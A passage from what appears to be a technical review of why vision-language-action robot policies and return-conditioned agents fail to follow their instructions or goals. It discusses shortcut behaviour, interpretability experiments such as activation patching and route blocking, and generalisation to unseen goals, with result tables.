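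In π0, SmolVLA and the SmolVLA variant with the earlier image-and-text model, the image pushed the activity towards the shortcut in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction then pushed it back towards the requested task in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, this correction was weak or went the wrong way. SmolVLA therefore seems to resist the shortcut by using the instruction to override the camera cue, not by failing to register the cue.

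A second measure, language share, compares the influence of the two inputs. Draw a line between the two reference points. S_L is how far the activity moves along that line, on average, when the instruction changes and the image stays the same. S_V is how far it moves when the camera angle changes and the instruction stays the same. Then

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

If changing the instruction moves the activity by 3 units and changing the angle moves it by 1, the language share is 0.75. SmolVLA began training with a comparatively high share, and pretraining on robot movements raised the starting share for both SmolVLA and π0. Ordinary training on the two tasks raised the share only slightly or lowered it.

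However, a high language share doesn't guarantee obedience. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image during training, the share rose above 90% in every model they tried, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%. Their remedy, task scrubbing, worked better. Both internal measures average over many positions in the network, and the robot's movement may depend on details that the averages lose.

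The pattern of an early visual cue and a later correction by language may not hold for all VLAs. Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching to find where the instruction affects movements in two other models. In GR00T N1.7 the effects were mainly in early layers, and in π0.5 they were in the earliest layers and some later ones. Both models reacted especially strongly when the instruction swapped directions such as "left" and "right". But these tests used ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, without a planted cue pointing to another task, so they don't show where language overrides a shortcut.

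## Robots that use the instruction to pick a familiar movement

A robot that takes an instruction shortcut depends heavily on its instruction, but uses it to recall a familiar movement or place. This is harder to detect than a scene shortcut because the robot responds to both of its inputs.

### Looking up a movement

Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut with an idealised lookup model. Each training instruction goes with one familiar movement. Given a new instruction g, the policy finds the training instruction whose encoding is closest to that of g. Call this k(g). The policy then makes the movement that went with it:

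π_lookup(a | s, g) = π(a | k(g))

The scene s has dropped out of the right-hand side. A grounded policy instead works out what the instruction refers to, r(g), and finds it in the current scene:

π_grounded(a | s, g) = π(a | m(s, r(g)))

Here m(s, r(g)) might be the plate's current position. If the plate was in the same place in every demonstration, both policies fit the data equally well. (This is why Chen and colleagues' remedy adds scenes in which the same instruction requires a different movement.)

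The two policies behave differently once the scene or the instruction changes. If the bowl and plate swap places, the lookup policy still goes to the plate's old position. If the instruction changes, the lookup policy's behavior depends on which training instruction is closest to the new one. It may repeat the scene's usual task or switch to another trained task that wasn't requested.

Every real robot policy needs the camera to guide its grasp, so none is a pure lookup table from instructions to movements. Chen and colleagues propose that the instruction selects a familiar movement, which the policy then adjusts using vision.

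### What π0.5 did when the task changed

The 381 episodes with an altered scene or instruction test this proposal. The table breaks the results down by type of change.

| Suite and change | Episodes | Repeated the original task | Did another trained task | Met or nearly met the new requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
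| Goal: several of these at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial: new description of the bowl's location | 60 | 1 | 7 | 47 |
| Object: target swapped with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| Object: target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Object: swapped and moved 10 cm | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: all changes | 72 | 56 | 2 | 7 |
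| All, including 3 with a shortened instruction | 381 | 200 | 59 | 101 |

In five more episodes, the robot joined pieces of different familiar movements. Overall, it followed familiar behaviour in 69% of episodes, met or nearly met the new requirement in 27%, and moved incoherently in the other 4%. A familiar movement can still be correct after two of the changes, the 10 cm move and the new description of the bowl's location. Excluding those changes, the robot followed familiar behaviour in 87% of episodes. In the same 381 tests, GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73%, met the new requirement in 14%, and moved incoherently in 13%.

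These totals are weaker evidence for the lookup model than they appear, because a robot that repeats the original task after the instruction changes might have matched the new wording to the old instruction or ignored the wording altogether. Most of the 200 repeats fit either explanation. The switches to another trained task are more informative, and 44 of the 59 came from the Goal suite, where the scene stayed the same and only the instruction changed. The robot also switched more often when more of the instruction changed, from 2 of 33 episodes with a new verb to 21 of 30 with several changes at once, which is the pattern a lookup by similarity would produce.

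In nine episodes, the target was both swapped and moved. The instruction stayed the same, but another object now stood 10 cm from where the target used to be. In all nine, the arm followed that object to its shifted position and picked it up. The robot adjusted its movement for the 10 cm shift, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates, but it selected the wrong object.

### Reading and replacing the internal state

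If the lookup model is right, an altered instruction should put the network in a state close to the one for the task the robot ends up doing. Chen and colleagues checked this in 45 Goal episodes where π0.5 had switched tasks. They kept the scene fixed, computed the internal state for each of the ten training instructions, and ranked these states by closeness to the state under the altered instruction. In 34 of the 45 episodes, the closest state was the one for the task the robot did. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 episodes.

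A match like this could still be a by-product of something else. The state-replacement experiment is better evidence because it changed the state directly. It covered all 50 suitable pairs of tasks in the Object suite, with four runs each, and the arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of the 200 runs. The runs with a replaced state never completed either task, while the control runs, which kept the original state, always completed the original task.

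The experiment shows that the state affects where the arm goes, but not that it holds a complete movement the robot can carry out. The experiment also couldn't separate the instruction's effect from the image's, but a smaller test on recorded frames from a physical arm did. Swapping only the instruction's contribution redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, while swapping only the image's contribution did so in about a fifth. The arm never carried out these predicted movements.

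The replacement worked on some pairs of tasks and not others. It redirected π0.5 in all four runs for 25 pairs and in none for 21. GR00T N1.7 ended nearer the other object in 121 of 200 runs. The replacement never redirected it on 19 pairs, and on 14 of these it never redirected π0.5 either. The two models have quite different designs, so the scenes may explain the shared failures. Zhang and colleagues note that in training, the requested objects in this suite stand in one of only two places. If the replaced state conveys a place and not an object, it would send the arm back to the original object whenever the two tasks' requested objects stand in the same place. Checking the layouts of the resistant pairs would test this.

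### Telling the two shortcuts apart

Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the target and another object. Five of six VLAs then went to the target's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never to the target. The sixth, π0.5, reached the target in some episodes. Either shortcut could explain why the models went to the old position.

To tell the two shortcuts apart, they asked for a different object in five familiar scenes, chosen so that each shortcut led to a different place and neither led to the requested object. The table shows where the gripper first closed in 200 episodes per model, or 100 for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA.

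| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 3% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

Three models took the scene shortcut, and the three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut.

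The shortcut a model takes also seems to depend on the test. In Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, SmolVLA resisted the camera-angle cue and π0 followed it, but here SmolVLA followed the scene and π0 followed the instruction. The results for π0.5 are even harder to reconcile. In Jiang and colleagues' test on the same suite, it mostly headed for the original object, which looks like a scene shortcut. In their trials on a physical arm, it did so 80.8% of the time and went for the requested object 10.8% of the time.

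Some of this disagreement may arise because the suite has only two training places. When the requested object's training place is also the place of the scene's usual task, the instruction shortcut leads to the original object, just as the scene shortcut would. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases. But this overlap can't explain all of the disagreement, because π0.5 went for either the original or the requested object in 99.5% of Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials, so it almost never went to a third place. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of the model. Until someone runs both tests on the same version, it is safer to say that π0.5 can take either shortcut than that it favors one.

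### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

When the target moves, π0.5 may go to the old place because it can't find the target, or because something else outweighs the target's new position. Zhang and colleagues first measured attention from the words naming an object to each part of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention on the named object was 6.4 times the average for the image, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 times in the four other VLAs they measured. So π0.5 appears to locate the object even when the arm goes somewhere else.

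Attention shows where information could flow, not whether the robot uses it. In π0.5, information from the instruction can reach the movements by two routes:

- On the image-mediated route, the parts of the network that represent the image read the instruction, and the part that generates movements then reads them. The word "butter" can in this way mark where the butter is.
- On the direct route, the part that generates movements reads the instruction's own positions in the network.

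Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in 200 episodes where the target had swapped places with another object. They left two of the five tasks out of their count of correct reaches, because in those two the robot could have reached the target's new location by habit. The table can therefore show more completed tasks than correct reaches.

| Route blocked | Correct reaches | Went to the target's old place | Completed the task |
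|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image-mediated | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Blocking the image-mediated route removed every correct reach, so π0.5 was already using what it knew about the target's location. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the correct reaches and roughly halved the trips to the old place. The same instruction was pulling the arm towards the target by one route and away from it by the other. (Zhang and colleagues also use this contrast to guide the robot without retraining it.)

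The last row complicates their conclusion that the direct route carries the shortcut. With both routes blocked, the instruction cannot affect the movements, yet the arm still went to the old place in 86 of 200 episodes. The scene must therefore account for some of its tendency to go there. Opening the direct route raised the number of trips to the old place from 86 to 112 when the image-mediated route was blocked, and from 61 to 119 when it was open.

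A further experiment gives better evidence about what the direct route carries, because it changes the instruction on that route alone. In a task where the target was a carton of orange juice, the gripper first closed at a second object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes when the direct route carried that object's instruction. It never did so when the direct route carried the orange juice instruction or nothing. When the image-mediated route was also blocked, the gripper went there in all 50 episodes with the second object's instruction on the direct route, compared with 30 of 50 with nothing on it. In a task with alphabet soup, the soup's own instruction drew the arm to the soup's training place. The strength of the effect evidently varies between objects, and the experiment covered only these two tasks.

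Blocking the direct route didn't help π0, which went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. π0 showed no sign of locating moved objects from their names, so the direct route probably had little to override.

π0.5 has the same weakness with some objects. The name "barbecue sauce" drew less attention to the sauce than another object's name did. Jiang and colleagues happened to use barbecue sauce to illustrate misplaced attention in π0.5. When they changed the request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, attention stayed on the tomato sauce. That example may reflect trouble with one object more than a general failure to connect names with images.

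### Why familiar scenes hide the conflict

In the original scenes, either route was usually enough for π0.5 to reach the right object. It did so in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked and, in a repeat with 250 episodes, in 213 with the image-mediated route blocked. A researcher who ran only the first test could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the direct route does almost nothing. When the butter has not been moved, finding it and going to its usual place require the same movement. Training on such scenes therefore doesn't favor the route that will still work after the butter moves.

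In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on the original versions of all four LIBERO suites. They blocked the movement-generating part of π0.5 from accessing the text, blocked the exchange of information between the image and text, or did both.

| Connections blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Text to movements | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
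| Between image and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Both | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

The Goal results are the most informative, because the robot needs the instruction there to know which task to do. Blocking the direct route didn't lower its success rate. When only the direct route was left, the robot succeeded 11.5% of the time, about as often as it does with no instruction. So the direct route can pull the arm towards a remembered place, but on Goal it wasn't enough for the robot to select and complete even a familiar task. When π0.5 switches to the wrong trained task on Goal, as it did in Chen and colleagues' tests, the instruction may well be acting through the image, which would mean that shortcuts can use the image-mediated route too.

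On Long, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but blocking the text's direct route as well brought it back to 71.5%. That is almost exactly what Fang and colleagues measured for π0.5 on Long with no instruction at all. The robot can therefore often do these tasks without the exchange. The zero more likely arose because text that has had no contact with the image puts the network in an unfamiliar state that disrupts the movement. The fall to 39.0% is also a poor guide to the instruction's importance. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the instruction's words, and not the markers around them, average success over the four suites fell by just 1.3 percentage points.

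Models differ in how information reaches the movements they generate. When Shi and colleagues stopped OpenVLA from reading the text while generating movements, it never succeeded on any suite. OpenVLA places the text after the image, so information can pass from the image positions to the text positions but not back. Blocking the text positions therefore removes both the instruction and much of what the model has computed about the scene.

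### How a name becomes a location

In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) traced this process in π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They used activation patching with 13 pairs of household objects, each arranged in both left-right orders.

Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. In a second run, the objects have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is again on the left. The researchers copied the early-layer activity at the word "banana" from the second run into the first. The arm then went right, to the banana. If the copied activity had represented a location, the arm would still have gone left. This suggests that early-layer activity at the noun represents which object to pick up.

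Deeper in the network, the text positions encode the target's location. When two runs used the same instruction but had the objects swapped, copying the deeper text activity from one run to the other sent the arm to the other side. In π0.5, some of the image positions also encoded the target's location.

A pure lookup policy couldn't behave this way, because it would always produce the same movement for the same instruction. All three models combined the instruction with the scene, at least at the start of an episode with two objects and two possible places. But Swann and colleagues didn't test cases where an object's current place conflicted with a strongly remembered one, which is when the instruction shortcut shows up. And they measured how far a patch shifted the planned path towards the path for the other object, rather than whether the robot picked up the right object.

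Their results also complicate the two-route explanation. If text positions hold a location worked out from the current scene, the direct route in π0.5 carries useful information as well as habits. Blocking that route would remove both, and the rise from 29 to 64 correct reaches would be the net effect.

The part of each model that generates movements draws mostly on a band of one to three layers. When the researchers trained MolmoBot with only 3 of its 36 connections to that part, it averaged 46.7% success, compared with 46.9% with all 36. When they copied activity in that band from a run with a different object and layout but the same target location, the path changed by at most about 2% of the distance between the two objects' paths. The target location seems to be already set in these layers.

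### How far a familiar movement can adapt

If the instruction selects a movement and vision adjusts it, small changes to the scene should cause fewer errors than large ones. Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO's Goal scenes to new places and left their old places empty. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the requested object.

| Model | Moved less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
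|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

π0-FAST often reached objects that had moved a short way, although its attention didn't reliably follow them by name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cameras can correct a movement once the gripper is near the object, even if the robot never located the object from its name. In π0.5, attention from the movement-generating part to the object fell as the gripper got further away, particularly through the camera on the wrist. An arm that sets off towards the wrong place may therefore get little help from vision until it arrives there.

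A robot may also need to change how it moves, not only where. Xinnuo Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested this by making containers heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks, such as increasing a white mug from 16.5 g to 186.1 g. The cue to the extra weight was either an instruction describing the container as full or an image showing its contents. Success fell, and most of the six VLAs lifted the heavier objects in much the same way as the originals. Three changed their movements, but they were reacting to the new words or pixels. None lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do.

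This is weaker evidence about obedience than the tests with moved objects, because the instruction never asked for a slower lift. The robots also had little chance to learn to lift heavy objects more slowly from LIBERO, which gives every object the same density, so a full mug in its demonstrations would weigh no more than an empty one. Pretraining on other robot data might have taught them about weight, but Xu found only weak evidence of this. In seven pretrained VLAs, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity at an object's name identified the heavier of two objects with an accuracy 19 percentage points above chance, compared with 41 points for identifying an object's category, such as food or tool.

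## Agents told how much reward to obtain

Some agents take as their goal input the return, or total reward, that they should obtain. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, suggest that game developers could use a single such agent to provide opponents at every skill level. Obedience is easy to measure in these agents because a tester can request several returns and plot the return obtained against the return requested. The points lie on the diagonal if the agent obeys and on a flat line if it ignores the request. If they lie on another sloping line, the agent is sensitive to the goal but does not obey it.

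### How the number enters the network

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed using rewards as inputs, whereas standard reinforcement learning predicts them. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this proposal into a practical algorithm, with agents that follow commands to obtain a given return within a given time. Training doesn't require good demonstrations, because any recorded episode is a correct example of how to obtain the return it ended with. Hindsight experience replay uses the same idea, with a target state in place of a return.

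Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They write each recorded episode as a sequence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is an observation, a is an action, and R̂ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If an episode's rewards were 2, 0 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict each action from the part of the sequence before it. The loss is the log-loss for discrete actions, such as button presses, and the squared error for continuous movements. It measures the difference between predicted and recorded actions, not the difference between the requested return and the return obtained.

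Future rewards are unknown while the agent is running, so the user supplies the first return-to-go, such as 6 for a three-step episode. The program then subtracts each reward as it arrives.

| Agent | Step 1: to go, reward | Step 2: to go, reward | Step 3: to go, reward | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the number | 6, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the number | 6, 4 | 2, 4 | −2, 4 | −6 |

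The number left at the end is the requested return minus the return obtained. The second agent had already collected more than the requested return by step 3, but it kept acting as before.

### Whether the agents use the number

Chen, Lu and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range and found that the obtained return was highly correlated with it on every task. On Pong and on HalfCheetah and Walker, two simulated robots that learn to run or walk, the two matched almost perfectly. (The correlation alone is weaker evidence, since an agent that always obtained half of what the user asked for would have a perfect correlation.)

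Tanaka and colleagues got a very different result with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Whatever return they requested, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, as it does for the second agent in the table above.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen, Lu and colleagues didn't test Ant. The next table gives the average error Tanaka and colleagues measured over seven evenly spaced targets, scaled so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. An agent that always obtained 50 would have an average error of 28.6. "Single-policy data" come from one half-trained policy, and "varied data" are the episodes an agent recorded while learning.

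| Robot | Single-policy data: Decision Transformer | Single-policy data: redesign | Varied data: Decision Transformer | Varied data: redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 37.3 | 26.3 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 36.9 | 36.3 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Hopper | 16.3 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| Walker | 23.6 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 4.0 |

With varied data, the Decision Transformer's errors were fairly small for HalfCheetah and Walker, in line with the earlier paper, but much larger for Ant. Tanaka and colleagues describe its return for Ant as constant, which can't be quite right, because a constant return would have given an even larger error of at least 28.6. The two papers disagree about Pong, where Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 20.4.

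With single-policy data, the Decision Transformer's average error was 28.5, about the same as if it had always obtained 50. Chen, Lu and colleagues report scores for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker that fit this. On single-policy data, the Decision Transformer asked for a high return and plain imitation without a target both averaged 61.4. On varied data, the Decision Transformer averaged 62.0 and plain imitation averaged 22.9. One policy's returns probably differ mostly by chance, so they carry little information about which actions the policy took. The network can therefore ignore the return with almost no increase in its training loss.

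*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the training data came from a simulated shop that charged the top price at least 85% of the time. Plain imitation, the Decision Transformer and a simpler return-conditioned network all learned to charge the top price every time, so their earnings were identical.

The varied data for Ant contain a wide range of returns, so lack of variety doesn't explain the failure there. The agent's recent history may have made the target redundant. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer did better on Atari games when it saw more of the episode so far, and suggested that this lets it identify which policy produced the actions. But the target is less useful to a network that can infer from the last few movements whether it is copying a good or a bad policy.

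### Attention and the redesign

Tanaka and colleagues blame the architecture. In the Decision Transformer trained on Ant, they measured the attention from the current observation to each earlier part of the sequence. Most of it went to other observations and very little to the returns-to-go.

This suggests that the target had little influence, but doesn't prove it. Attention produces a weighted sum of vectors, so what each input contributes depends on its vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 20 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2. The measurements also cover only the network's first layer, and averaging them over whole episodes could hide a few moments when the target mattered a lot. The obtained returns are better evidence because they come from changing the target.

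The redesigned network gives the return its own routes into the computation. It first processes observations and actions without the returns, then brings the returns in by two mechanisms. One is a separate attention step that can draw only on returns-to-go, so observations can't compete for the weight. A learned scaling controls how strongly its result counts. The other uses the return-to-go at each step to rescale and shift the network's representation x of the observation or action at that step:

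x′ = (1 + γ) × normalised x + β

Here γ and β are vectors that small networks compute from the return-to-go.

The redesign's average error was 44.6% lower than the Decision Transformer's on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and 65.5% lower on four Atari games. (The paper's introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, but its detailed results suggest that those are roughly the shares of the error that remained.) Most of the Atari improvement came from one game, Qbert, where the error fell from 184.1 to 40.7, which is still higher than the error of an agent that always obtained the middle return.

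Tanaka and colleagues also tested parts of the redesign separately on the varied data. The table gives the error as a percentage of the Decision Transformer's.

| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attention, no learned scaling | 74% | 85% | 99% | 87% |
| Separate attention with learned scaling | 42% | 32% | 93% | 63% |
| Rescale and shift only | 19% | 28% | 59% | 56% |
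| Full redesign | 15% | 25% | 36% | 50% |

Forcing a whole attention step onto the returns reduced the error by only 1% to 26% on its own, which suggests that low attention was not the main problem. Rescaling and shifting, which brings in the return without using attention, worked much better, apparently because it gives the return a stronger effect on the network's computation. Neither mechanism helped much on HalfCheetah with single-policy data, where the error fell only from 36.9 to 36.3. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven spread of returns in those data.

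### Asking for more than the data contain

An agent can interpret the requested return correctly and still fail to obtain it. If no recorded episode earned that return, training doesn't determine what the agent should do. It may still do well. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen, Lu and colleagues could usefully request more than the best recorded return, but they say the Decision Transformer can handle such requests only sometimes. Target states outside the data pose a similar problem.

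Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a limit on how far an agent can fall short of the requested return on average:

shortfall ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest chance that an action doesn't have its usual result. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes must have earned the requested return. The result assumes unlimited data and a program that subtracts rewards as described above. If nothing is random after the start, ε is 0 and there is no shortfall. With 10 steps and ε = 0.001, the limit on the shortfall is 1.2 when one episode in ten earned the requested return. When only one in a hundred did, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return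 is 10.

When training data is limited, return-conditioned agents can fail to obtain returns that are rare in it, even if the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a point wandering at random around a plane, where it earned 1 per step in a central region and −1 per step in a larger ring around it. Few if any of the recorded paths earned a positive total, and return-conditioned agents trained on them never learned to earn one.

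The data may contain every part of a good episode but no recording of the whole episode. Suppose one recording goes from A to B and then does badly, while another goes from C to B and then does well. An agent starting at A could earn a high return by following the first recording to B and the second from there. But no recording that starts at A has a high return, so the data has no example of a high return being requested there. Methods that estimate the value of each step can combine recordings this way, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that return-conditioned agents can't in general.

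### Asking for a lucky outcome

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The recorded policy, β, chose each half the time. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has learned the data perfectly chooses actions with probability

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

If the user asks for 10, the agent chooses the safe action with probability 0, because that action never gives a reward of 10. It chooses the risky action with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1 and gets an average reward of 1. If the user asks for 5, it chooses the safe action and gets 5. The agent's action depends entirely on the requested reward, but asking for 10 produces a lower average reward than asking for 5.

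More data won't help, because the agent has already learned the probabilities exactly. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of a similar gamble. Even with the best target, the model averaged −0.02, although one action always paid 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, return-conditioned agents did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 5% of that data.

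Paster and colleagues proved that such an agent can reliably reach a goal from the data only if whether an episode reached that goal is independent of how the environment's random events turned out. A return of 10 fails this condition because it occurs only when the gamble succeeds. They therefore group episodes by what the agent did, regardless of luck, and label each episode with its group's average return. In the example, every safe episode is labeled 5 and every risky one 1, even if it returned 10. On the game 2048, this raised the best success rate from 57% to 81%. *ACT*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), replaces the return with an action's estimated advantage, which is how much better the action is than average in the same situation. The recorded policy averages 3, so the safe action has an advantage of 2 and the risky one −2.

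Sometimes no requested return leads to the best action. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, but the recorded policy chose A only 10% of the time and B the other 90%. The two actions produced a reward of 1 equally often, so an agent asked for a return of 1 picks each half the time and averages 0.5. Always choosing A would average 0.9.

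That is still a large improvement on the recorded policy, which earned 0.18. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that copying the actions from successful episodes never lowers the success rate, provided that success means what the user wants. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates under the recorded policy, divided by the square of their mean. The gain is tiny when the actions have similar success rates. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%.

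Returns have to be turned into successes before this guarantee applies. Russo's faithful method labels each episode a success with probability proportional to its return. A common alternative counts every return above some threshold as a success. Applied to the gamble between 5 and 10, they give these results:

| What counts as success | Chance of choosing the safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|
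| Nothing (copy the recorded policy) | 50% | 3.00 |
| Random label, with probability return/10 | 83% | 4.33 |
| Return above 4 | 91% | 4.64 |
| Return above 9 | 0% | 1.00 |

A moderate threshold does better than the faithful method because it separates the two actions more sharply. A threshold that only a lucky gamble can pass makes the agent perform worse than the policy it learned from. Russo found the same pattern in an example with 100 actions. A user who doesn't know how much of a recorded return was luck may therefore ask for too much and get less than plain imitation would have earned.

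## Goals the agent was never trained on

Return-conditioned agents often fail when a user requests more reward than their training episodes contained. A target position, an instruction or a combination of familiar words can also lie outside the training data. An agent that fails on such a goal may be ignoring the goal input, treating it as a similar goal from training, or interpreting it correctly but lacking the skill to achieve it.

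Where the agent ends up helps tell these explanations apart. Suppose a robot learned to push a box to targets on the right half of a table. A tester then requests two targets on the left half, giving each position in centimetres to the right of and behind the table's centre.

| Explanation | Where the box ends, target (−20, 10) | Where the box ends, target (−20, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the target | (15, 0) | (15, 0) |
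| Treats it as the nearest trained target | (0, 10) | (0, −10) |
| Lacks the skill | (−12, 8) | (−9, −3) |

A robot without the skill pushes the box towards each target, but badly, and may stop short. A robot whose network only partly registers the new coordinates could also stop short, so the tester should check the skill separately. One way is to start the box at the far right, where some trained targets require the same long push to the left. If the robot manages that push, lack of skill probably isn't the problem.

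### New positions for a target

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't practise. In the simplest task, a point moves around a plane. The targets in the recordings were mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test targets were spread around the whole of two circles, of radius 10 and 20. One rule reaches every target: move by g − s, the target position minus the current position, up to the maximum step.

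Plain imitation generalised well from clean expert recordings but not from noisy ones. CQL+HER, a pessimistic method, estimates how much future reward each action will bring and lowers the estimate for actions missing from the data. This protects the agent from actions that look good only because they are untested. But the point has to take untested actions to reach the lower half, and after CQL+HER training on clean expert data, it stayed in the upper half.

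Weighted imitation did well on every dataset. It trains the network to copy recorded actions, giving each one a weight proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the average action for that goal and β sets how strongly the weight depends on A. It also discards actions with a low A. The network therefore learns mostly from the better examples, and training doesn't penalise the actions it extrapolates for a new goal.

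Yang and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds how far a policy can fall short of an expert. The bound is a constant times the sum of four terms: the error in imitating the weighted data, the gap between those data and an expert, the difference between the training and test distributions of states and goals, and a term that shrinks as the data grow. Better weights reduce the gap to the expert. But if the test goals never occur in training, the difference between distributions is at its maximum, and the bound exceeds any possible shortfall. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for entirely new goals, and the case for using weighted imitation on them rests on experiments.

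The main experiments tested a simulated robot arm and hand on 9 tasks that matched the training data and 17 that didn't. GOAT, Yang and colleagues' method, also gives more weight to examples where several value estimates disagree.

| Method | Type | Success, 9 familiar tasks | Success, 17 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT (best version) | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% |
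| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| CQL+HER | Pessimistic | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| MSG+HER | Pessimistic | 68.5% | 43.1% |
| Plain imitation | Unweighted | 59.5% | 21.7% |

The averages make pessimism look worse for new goals than it is, because CQL+HER was already poor at some familiar tasks, such as sliding a puck. A fairer comparison is a lifting task that both CQL+HER and WGCSL had mastered. CQL+HER succeeded 100.0% of the time for low targets like those in training and 44.6% for high targets, while WGCSL succeeded 98.6% and 66.6% of the time. But weighting alone isn't enough, since GoFAR did worse on the new tasks than both pessimistic methods.

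Some of the 17 new tasks have familiar targets and change only where the object starts. Comparing them with the other new tasks shows how much of the difficulty comes from the goal.

| Task and method | Nothing new | New target | New start | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, plain imitation | 78.9% | 25.6% | 33.5% | 20.9% |
| Pushing, GOAT | 96.2% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| Picking up, plain imitation | 52.9% | 5.6% | 37.2% | 3.3% |
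| Picking up, GOAT | 96.5% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Sliding, plain imitation | 60.3% | 15.7% | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Sliding, GOAT | 82.0% | 45.1% | 79.6% | 52.5% |

In pushing, a new starting place lowered success almost as much as a new target, which means much of the failure there has little to do with the goal input. New targets lowered success more in the other two tasks. In sliding, both methods did better when the start and the target were both new than when only the target was, perhaps because the puck then stayed on one side of the table, as it had in training. That would suggest the agents lacked a skill, but success rates alone can't confirm this.

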